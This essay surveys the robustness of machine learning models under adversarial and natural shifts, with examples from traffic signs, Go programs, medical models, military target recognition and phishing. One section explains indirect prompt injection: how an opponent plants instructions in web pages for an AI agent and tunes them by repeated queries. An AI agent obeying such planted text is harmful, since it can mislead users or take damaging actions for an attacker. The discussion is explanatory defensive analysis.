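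Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. An image classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video filmed in a car moving at up to 20 mph. The classifier read the unaltered sign correctly throughout. A second design, made to look like graffiti, worked in ten of the 15 positions. Against another classifier, similar stickers worked in 12 of 15 positions and 87.5% of the sampled video frames.

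The researchers had built both classifiers, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With a looser, partly random crop, the first classifier gave a wrong answer 90% of the time and the intended wrong answer 70% of the time. A car also needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that these signs did not fool detectors, though Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version did. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, so the opponent would not have to alter every sign.

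Most newer tests of road signs are still small. For *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), researchers pinned printed signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Almost invisible changes to the signs worked in three of four cases. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that patches along the edge of a sign had some success across distances and angles. The signs in that test fitted on A4 paper, so they were much smaller than real ones.

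### Tests on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available types of machine learning model.

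The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, with three runs of each. The attacks succeeded in every run for two combinations and in none for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average in the original papers, which had mostly tested the attacks on other academic models, was 51.6%.

Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. An opponent who wants to hide stop signs from that car can choose an attack that worked, so the 100% matters more to the car's owner than the 6.7%. But three runs are too few to be sure of either a success or a failure. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 29% after three successes and up to 71% after three failures.

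The researchers suggest that memory explains much of the resistance. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign a minute after seeing it for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of working at each, they hide the sign on only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. A fake sign, however, has to be recognised only once, so with an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it would succeed on about 65% of approaches.

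Memory doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, so they provide no evidence about rain, darkness or normal driving speeds.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a system that performs far better than people still has such weaknesses. The system was KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it. The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

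The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it exploited a different weakness. It steered the game towards positions where KataGo had built a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the attacker could capture the ring.

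KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. The new attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version and 95.7% of 1,052 against the protected one. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on an expensive home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it may have had little practice with the positions that the attacker creates. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. A rule that called in a person whenever KataGo's confidence was low would have done so too late.

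Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. But once it was found, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other people have since used the method against several other Go programs.

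### Defences against a new attacker

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. At a low search setting, the original attacker then won none of 50 games. After further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the second, they trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the other's latest version. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's convolutional network. The table gives results for attackers trained or adapted to beat each defended program.

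| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on example positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
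| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more deeply. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. A defender who knows exactly which attack is coming can therefore prepare for it with relatively little computing.

But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people can defend against equally easily, while KataGo had to learn each one separately. Similarly, practising one set of camera changes didn't help the robot policy trained on *LIBERO-Plus* with another set. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat.

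Go should favour the defender in some ways, because the attacker has few legal moves and the defending program is far stronger than any person. But both studies gave the attacker an advantage by letting it practise against a fixed copy of its target. This is realistic for software that anyone can download, but less so for a service that limits queries or changes often. Tseng and colleagues suggest that defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning might work better.

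### Agents that read an opponent's text

When an agent reads web pages, emails or shared documents, the people who wrote them choose part of its context. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an opponent plants instructions in this text in the hope that the agent will follow them. In Golsefid's tests, conflicting instructions made the performance of all four models collapse, which suggests why this attack might work. She ran the same tests on every model, whereas an opponent could adapt the wording to a particular model.

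The planted text might not need to contain an instruction. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, meaningless text made some answers worse, so an opponent could perhaps search for text that worsens a particular answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

An opponent who writes a web page normally can't see the model's weights or the user's request. But if the agent is a commercial product, the opponent can often buy access to it and test drafts of the page, which is a form of query access. A draft that works may stop working when the developer updates the model or the harness.

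The opponent may also get many tries with the same page. If randomness in how an agent generates its answers leads it to follow the planted text on 1% of visits, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 visits is again about 87%. This assumes that the visits are independent, which is more reasonable here than it was for the 200 conditions because the agent makes new random choices on each visit.

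An attack's measured success rate depends partly on how many tries the opponent had. The harm from a successful attack depends largely on what the harness lets the agent do. An agent that can only summarise a page might mislead its user, while one that can send emails or spend money could do damage before anyone notices. Developers can limit this damage by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, even if they can't prevent the model's mistake.

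### Whether the attacks would work in the field

The RAND researchers doubted that many published attacks would be useful in a real conflict. In their scenario, Blue searched for a valuable vehicle belonging to its opponent, Red, using AI to analyse pictures from aircraft, radar images and intercepted speech. They assumed that Red could change only the scene or the signals it sent, because an opponent who had broken into Blue's network could do worse things than alter pixels.

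For the camera test, the researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They gave Red full knowledge of Blue's three detection models. When they added such patterns to images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. The printed patterns had much less effect. At about 100 feet, they made a model detect the Jeep as two objects instead of one, and above that height they stopped working because the camera could not resolve their details. In a plausible mission, the aircraft would fly at about 25,000 feet, and the researchers estimated that Red might need patterns the size of a football field.

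Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues add that even an attack that worked on 99% of video frames might not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames per second, Blue would still detect it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to track it if the errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If the detections instead came in a three-second burst every five minutes, the attack would still work on 99% of frames, but the vehicle would go unseen for almost five minutes at a time.

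In the radar test, Red placed a small simulated metal reflector on each vehicle. Blue's score on a combined measure of finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. Placing the reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Red could therefore gain something from the first use, but a reflector also makes a bright spot that might attract attention.

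Blue could also compare readings from different sensors, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. This works only if the software combines the readings well. The RAND researchers point to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and a laser sensor, but its software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her movement, which the software needed to predict her path.

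The study covered only attempts to hide things, not decoys, which could waste the time of the people who check Blue's detections. The researchers also said their success rates were specific to the models they tested. They expected some attacks on speech systems to become practical, and cited one that needed only to query the system and had worked through the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory tests.

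### Crude changes

Simple changes can do more damage than precisely calculated ones. In the speech test, Blue's model identified the speakers in Mandarin recordings with 82% accuracy. A precisely calculated disturbance, too faint to hear, lowered this to 70%. Ordinary static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second) lowered it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate seriously reduced accuracy, though people couldn't hear the difference.

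The comparison put the precise attack at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it for software that transcribes speech rather than identifies speakers. But the attack also failed when the researchers transmitted the altered sound by radio, and it required full knowledge of a model, which adding static or lowering the sampling rate does not.

This makes the RAND study less reassuring. The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because Red often has cheaper and more effective options. But those options can still make Blue's model fail. An opponent who slows down a recording because the model performs badly on slowed recordings is causing an adversarial shift, even without calculating anything. Covering aircraft with tyres and altering phishing pages can work in the same way.

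In the robot experiments, turning the camera or changing the timing made policies fail, without anyone calculating a pattern for a particular model. An opponent who could turn the camera or slow the network would only need to find which of these changes worked.

But crude changes are often easier to notice. In the RAND tests, a statistical comparison clearly separated recordings with static or a lower sampling rate from normal ones, while the precise attack was much harder to distinguish. A defender could check for such differences, although an opponent may search for changes that the check misses. Training on several sampling rates might also fix the weakness to lower sampling rates, just as retraining fixed the weakness that the reflectors exploited.

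The experiments show that a deliberate search can find serious weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal, even in strong systems. They don't measure how often real opponents search this way or succeed. Researchers choose targets they can study and have more reason to publish successes than failures. The RAND team couldn't reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked. Real opponents have good reason to keep a working attack secret, and no alarm goes off when a model fails to detect a vehicle.

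## Records from hospitals, armed forces and security teams

Hospitals usually find out whether a patient had the disease that a model predicted, so researchers can check its predictions. An army whose missile misses an aircraft may never learn why. Medicine therefore has the best measurements of how models perform in new places, although nobody in the medical studies was trying to make the models fail.

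### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used the Indiana X-rays only to test the pneumonia models.

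Medical researchers often score such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of training images | New images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
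|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The two models trained at a single hospital each did worse at the other, by 0.055 and 0.085. Their results in Indiana are unclear because the images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model in Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

The model trained on both hospitals ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it did within either of those hospitals. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its score of 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined is misleading, because it makes this model appear to have lost the most in Indiana.

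That score was high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. A model can do well on the pooled images just by recognising the hospital. If the test images had these rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. In a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the first then comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time, and ranking by hospital gets all of those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only the hospital.

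A separate classifier correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the classifier could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image without the marker.

Even a model built for a single hospital can learn this kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a classifier could tell the two departments' X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the scanner helped predict the disease. The researchers noticed this difference in scanners only when they looked through the images. If the hospital later swapped the scanners, a model that relied on them could get worse, and the staff might not suspect why.

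To test the shortcut directly, Zech and colleagues selected sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The uneven rates raised the score at the two hospitals and probably made the model worse elsewhere. All four uneven sets led to lower scores in Indiana than the even set, but Indiana had only 39 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

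The simple comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret because the hospitals' labels differed. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used. Part of the drop may therefore come from the different definition of a positive X-ray rather than from brittleness. The patients also differed, since many at Mount Sinai were too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

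### How typical these drops are

One study of pneumonia can't show how often models get worse at a new hospital. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested 86 models on images from outside the original dataset.

| Change on outside images (scale from 0 to 1) | Models | Share |
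|---|---|---|
| No decrease | 16 | 19% |
| Any decrease | 70 | 81% |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 | 49% |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 | 24% |

If moving to new images made no difference, about half of the models would still score lower by chance. The actual figure was 81%, so the general decline is real. But about half of the models lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all, a much milder effect than the collapse of some robot policies when a camera moved. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital could not have used such features to predict which models would do badly on new images.

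The review covers only published research. The Radiological Society of North America's summary lists possible publication bias among the review's limits, along with outside datasets that were usually smaller than the original ones. Publication bias could skew the results either way. Developers may leave disappointing outside tests unpublished, which would make drops in performance look smaller than they are, while independent researchers may find failures easier to publish than successes, which would make the drops look larger.

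A model's performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model designed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped, but the second continued for another 11 months, when the disease and its treatment could have changed.

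O'Shea-Wheller and Murray take a much more pessimistic view in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (PLOS Biology, 2026). They argue that most measures of how well vision models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks, and that a test set for a complex task can never include all the variation that occurs in use. For example, an animal in front of a wildlife camera can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and among any other species.

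Their article is an opinion piece without new data, but it cites a 2020 study of a classifier trained on more than 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 projects across the United States. The classifier was about 97% accurate on photographs like those in its training data and as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. Accuracy can therefore fall by about 61 percentage points even when the training set is large and varied. The 36% is the worst result, however, so it doesn't show what accuracy a typical project should expect.

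O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also say that test scores may be unrelated to real error rates, or even inversely related to them. They cite work on the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. This can clearly happen, but not always, since classifiers' scores on the original ImageNet test did predict how they would rank on ImageNetV2.

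The article's practical advice doesn't depend on its stronger claims. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions in which a score should hold. They also want papers to link to online tools that let people try a model on their own labelled images. A project with unusual photographs would have learned from such a trial that the published score might not hold for them, but the trial covers only conditions the project has already encountered.

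### Sepsis warnings in use

The X-ray studies mostly tested models on stored images, but for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, there is evidence from a product in daily use. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was built from about 405,000 patient encounters (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*).

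In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

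The place, the years and the definition of sepsis all differed between Epic's analysis and the Michigan study, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to this gap. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and had set its onset at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and they discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The study does show that the published score was a poor guide to how useful the alerts would be in Michigan.

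The timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score may only reflect that suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment. Like the hospital's scanner, the doctor's order is a shortcut that predicts sepsis well in old records but is missing when a warning would help most.

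In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model before using it.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who develop sepsis |
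|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model did better than the old one at every site, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Local adjustment may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also switched to a different type of model, and nobody tested the new version without local adjustment.

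Large differences between sites remained. Michigan needed an alert score as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's score of 37. A hospital can avoid this mistake by checking the model on its own patients.

The lower AUC at Michigan may reflect harder cases rather than a failure of the model to transfer to a new hospital. Sepsis that begins in the emergency department is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay, and these emergency department cases made up 39% of the total at Michigan and 72% at Emory. Because sepsis is harder to predict in some hospitals' patients, a fair test of brittleness would compare the model with doctors at each site.

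The alerts may also have influenced the records used to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt them to do so, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

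The way an evaluation counts a model's scores can affect the result as much as the choice of hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. For the same patients, its AUC was 0.86 when they counted only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score. Someone who compared the first figure from one hospital with the second from another would find a drop of 0.24 even if the model performed equally well at both.

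### Military tests in changed conditions

The best-known military example comes from a single talk in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an oblique angle. The program then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said that it was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

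At least three things had changed: the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles. Any one of them could have caused most of the drop, or they could have caused it in combination, as some pairs of changes did in the robot tests. The number of missiles may also have changed how the test was scored. A program that finds four of the five missiles in a picture would succeed under one scoring rule and fail under another.

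Simpson gave no score for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. He also didn't say how many images the test used, and the Air Force published no data. An accuracy of 25% could mean 5 right answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%, or 500 out of 2,000, with an interval of about 23% to 27%.

The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence, not a measured success rate. Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". This could mean that its average confidence was 90% or that it was confident about nine in ten of its answers. The program was badly overconfident on either reading, but only the first would mean that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 points.

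Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited in the article, explains that models become brittle when their training data contain too many images from one type of sensor or viewpoint. Armed forces find this hard to fix. A carmaker can send out more vehicles to photograph pedestrians, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Developers partly fill the gap with artificial images. Nobody was trying to fool the program in this test, so the result concerns a natural shift, although the article also mentions the danger of deliberate deception.

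Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They suggest that ordinary conditions can greatly reduce the system's accuracy, but there is no matching figure for analysts in bad weather. If the analysts' accuracy also fell to 30%, the pictures may have shown too little for anyone to identify the objects.

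### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukraine had attacked repeatedly with long-range drones. Around the same time, it emerged that Ukraine was using a cruise missile said to find its target with an infrared camera. It had already received British and French missiles that work in a similar way. Such a missile compares its camera image with stored images of targets, and tyres might interfere with the match.

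The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats this explanation as confirmed, based on a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. She said that when somebody puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

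Moore's account is indirect evidence of Russia's intent. She is an informed observer, but she was interpreting an opponent's behaviour, and the article contains no Russian statement or document. Some people had suggested that the tyres were there to protect the aircraft from drones. However, Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the ground at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine at a naval base, and paint can't stop a drone. Deception is therefore the more likely purpose of the tyres, though they could have served both purposes.

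The evidence that the tyres worked is weaker. Moore didn't name the models that had difficulty or say how often they failed. A model that searches overhead images also differs from a missile's guidance system, which might match images without machine learning. So even if the tyres had defeated every missile, that would not prove they can fool the kind of model Moore was discussing.

Measuring the effect of the tyres properly would require comparing miss rates for aircraft with and without them. If six out of ten missiles missed aircraft with tyres and five out of ten missed aircraft without them, the difference could easily be luck. The two groups of aircraft would also need similar air defences. Russia might have the records needed for this comparison, and Ukraine might have some of them, but neither has a reason to publish them.

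Moore told the story to argue for faster retraining. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained soon after an opponent changes its appearance. If retraining takes six months, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. Faster retraining would help, but only after somebody has noticed that the model is missing planes.

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds drones with automatic targeting, told Military Times that such targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He is in a good position to know, but his estimate is rough. He gave no figure for targets without camouflage, and his estimate covers paint, nets and everything else that Russian troops use to hide.

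### Phishing and network attacks

Security teams face opponents every day, so their records might show which methods real attackers use against machine learning models. The strongest laboratory attacks use gradients, the slopes of the model's loss. Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, compared this research with practice and concluded that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify a single attacker who computed gradients.

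Attackers might not bother to study a model if they can evade it by trial and error. In phishing, for example, criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Suppose a detector compares pictures of web pages with a bank's real login page. A phisher can crop or blur the bank's logo, put the page online and see whether it gets blocked. If it does, the phisher can try a different crop. The phisher doesn't need to know anything about the model, but enough visitors must still believe that the page belongs to the bank.

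A single blurred logo is weak evidence of intent, because the phisher may just have copied the picture badly. It would be more convincing if the phisher changed the logo each time the detector blocked the page. To measure the effect, a security company also needs to know what share of altered pages its detector misses, and its own records can understate this. Suppose phishers put up 1,000 altered pages. The detector blocks 600 of them, and users report 40 of the 400 that it missed. The company then knows of 640 pages and calculates a miss rate of about 6%, when the true rate is 40%.

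There are further reasons to doubt that criminals use gradients against intrusion detectors, which look for signs of attack in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have no access to the model inside a company's detector and that the detector isn't built to answer their queries. They also can't adjust each traffic measurement independently, because sending more packets, for instance, usually also increases the number of bytes and the length of the connection. The paper repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intrusion that used gradients, and argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

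This conclusion suits the paper's argument against expensive defences, and the paper bases its claim that real cases are lacking on Apruzzese and colleagues rather than on a new search. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network log records the traffic an attacker sent but not how the attacker chose it. An attack calculated with gradients on a substitute model might therefore look like any other. The evidence does support the claim that attackers have easier options.

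### Putting the records together

The medical studies measured drops in performance without an opponent, while the reports of tyres and camouflage describe an opponent but contain few measurements. We cannot apply an average drop from radiology to a battlefield, where an opponent looks for the most damaging change. The metal marker in Zech and colleagues' X-rays would be easy to move, but nobody at those hospitals had a reason to move it to mislead a model. RAND's staged tests included an opponent and measured the results, but did not reproduce the conditions of a real war.

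The difference comes partly from who can check a model. Epic's sepsis model was proprietary, but hospitals had both its scores and their patients' records, so researchers in Michigan could evaluate it without the company's data. Their study still didn't appear until 2021, three years after the model's release. Secrecy also affected the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues got the developer's own performance figures for it, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, through a video meeting in 2025. By August of that year, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

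No outsider can check the Air Force's program in the same way. An armed force has reason to keep secret both the conditions in which its target recogniser fails, which opponents could exploit, and those in which it works well, which opponents could avoid. Outsiders therefore hear about these systems mainly when an official wants to make a point. Simpson was warning about training data and Moore was arguing for faster retraining, and each chose an example that supported the argument.

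Journalists then select again, because a dramatic failure makes a better story than a small drop. Suppose 100 organisations test their models in new conditions, and performance falls by 3 points in 90 of the tests and by 40 points in the other 10. The average drop is 6.7 points. If the public hears about five of the large drops and one of the small ones, the average reported drop is (5 × 40 + 3) / 6 ≈ 34 points. Every report could be accurate, and readers would still overestimate the average drop by a factor of five. A systematic review such as the one by Yu and colleagues reduces this problem by including unremarkable results, provided they were published.

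Details also change as a story spreads. Defense One described a surface-to-surface missile, but HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* called it a surface-to-air missile. In 2026, Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". That wording makes the program sound like a weapon that failed in the field, but Simpson had described a test with data from a second sensor.

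## Testing a model under changed conditions before deployment

Several conditions changed at once in the Air Force test that General Simpson described, so it is unclear which caused the errors. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the changes in advance and measuring the effect of each one separately before combining them.

### Testing a vehicle detector

Suppose a company sells a model that decides whether an aerial photograph contains a vehicle. The company tested the model on photographs taken at an oblique angle in clear weather, and a buyer wants to know how well it will work in other conditions. The numbers in this example are made up.

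The buyer's testers start by listing the conditions that can vary and who controls each one. The buyer controls the sensor and usually the viewing angle. Nobody controls the weather, although an opponent can wait for fog. The opponent controls anything added to the vehicle, such as branches tied to its roof. Less obvious conditions also belong on the list. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force should test AI, mentions dirt on a sensor and updates to its software.

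The testers then build a changed test set for each condition, keeping the correct answers the same. For the branch test, they photograph the same parked vehicles with and without branches over them. They also photograph piles of branches with no vehicle underneath, because a detector that treats every pile as a vehicle would otherwise get a perfect score. People who don't know the answers look for vehicles in the photographs. If they can't find a vehicle in the fog either, the photograph may not contain enough information, in which case the detector's failure isn't brittleness.

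Finally, the testers run the detector with the settings it will have in deployment. For each condition, they use 300 photographs with a vehicle and 300 without. A false alarm is a report of a vehicle in a photograph that has none.

| Condition | Vehicles found | False alarms | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 97% | 3% | 97% | 96% |
| New sensor | 91% | 9% | 91% | 95% |
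| Camera directly above | 88% | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| Fog | 80% | 2% | 89% | 85% |
| Branches on the roof | 70% | 4% | 83% | 94% |
| Branches, camera directly above | 22% | 4% | 59% | 93% |

To calculate an average, the testers need to know how common each condition will be. If the buyer expects the six conditions in 60%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 4% and 1% of cases, the detector will find about 92% of vehicles on average. The report should give that figure next to the worst result, 22%.

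The detector's confidence falls in fog, so a rule that sends low-confidence photographs to a person would catch some of those errors. When vehicles are under branches and the camera is directly above, average confidence is 34 percentage points higher than accuracy, so the same rule would catch few errors. If people found 82% of the vehicles in the fog photographs and 95% of those under branches from directly above, the fog errors would mostly come from poor visibility, while the branch errors would come from a weakness in the detector.

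The opponent can add branches but can't move the buyer's camera, so the buyer could also limit the damage by always filming at an oblique angle. At that angle, branches lower the detection rate to 70% instead of 22%. But the testers didn't try branches in fog, and an opponent could wait for fog before adding them.

### What each test design can miss

Many developers test their models on places and periods that they left out of training. WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) is a widely used collection of such tests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) describes three of its datasets. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In iWildCam, it identifies animals in photographs from cameras in new places. In FMoW, it classifies satellite images from 2016 to 2018 after training on images from 2002 to 2013, and its score is its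 accuracy in the world region where it performs worst.

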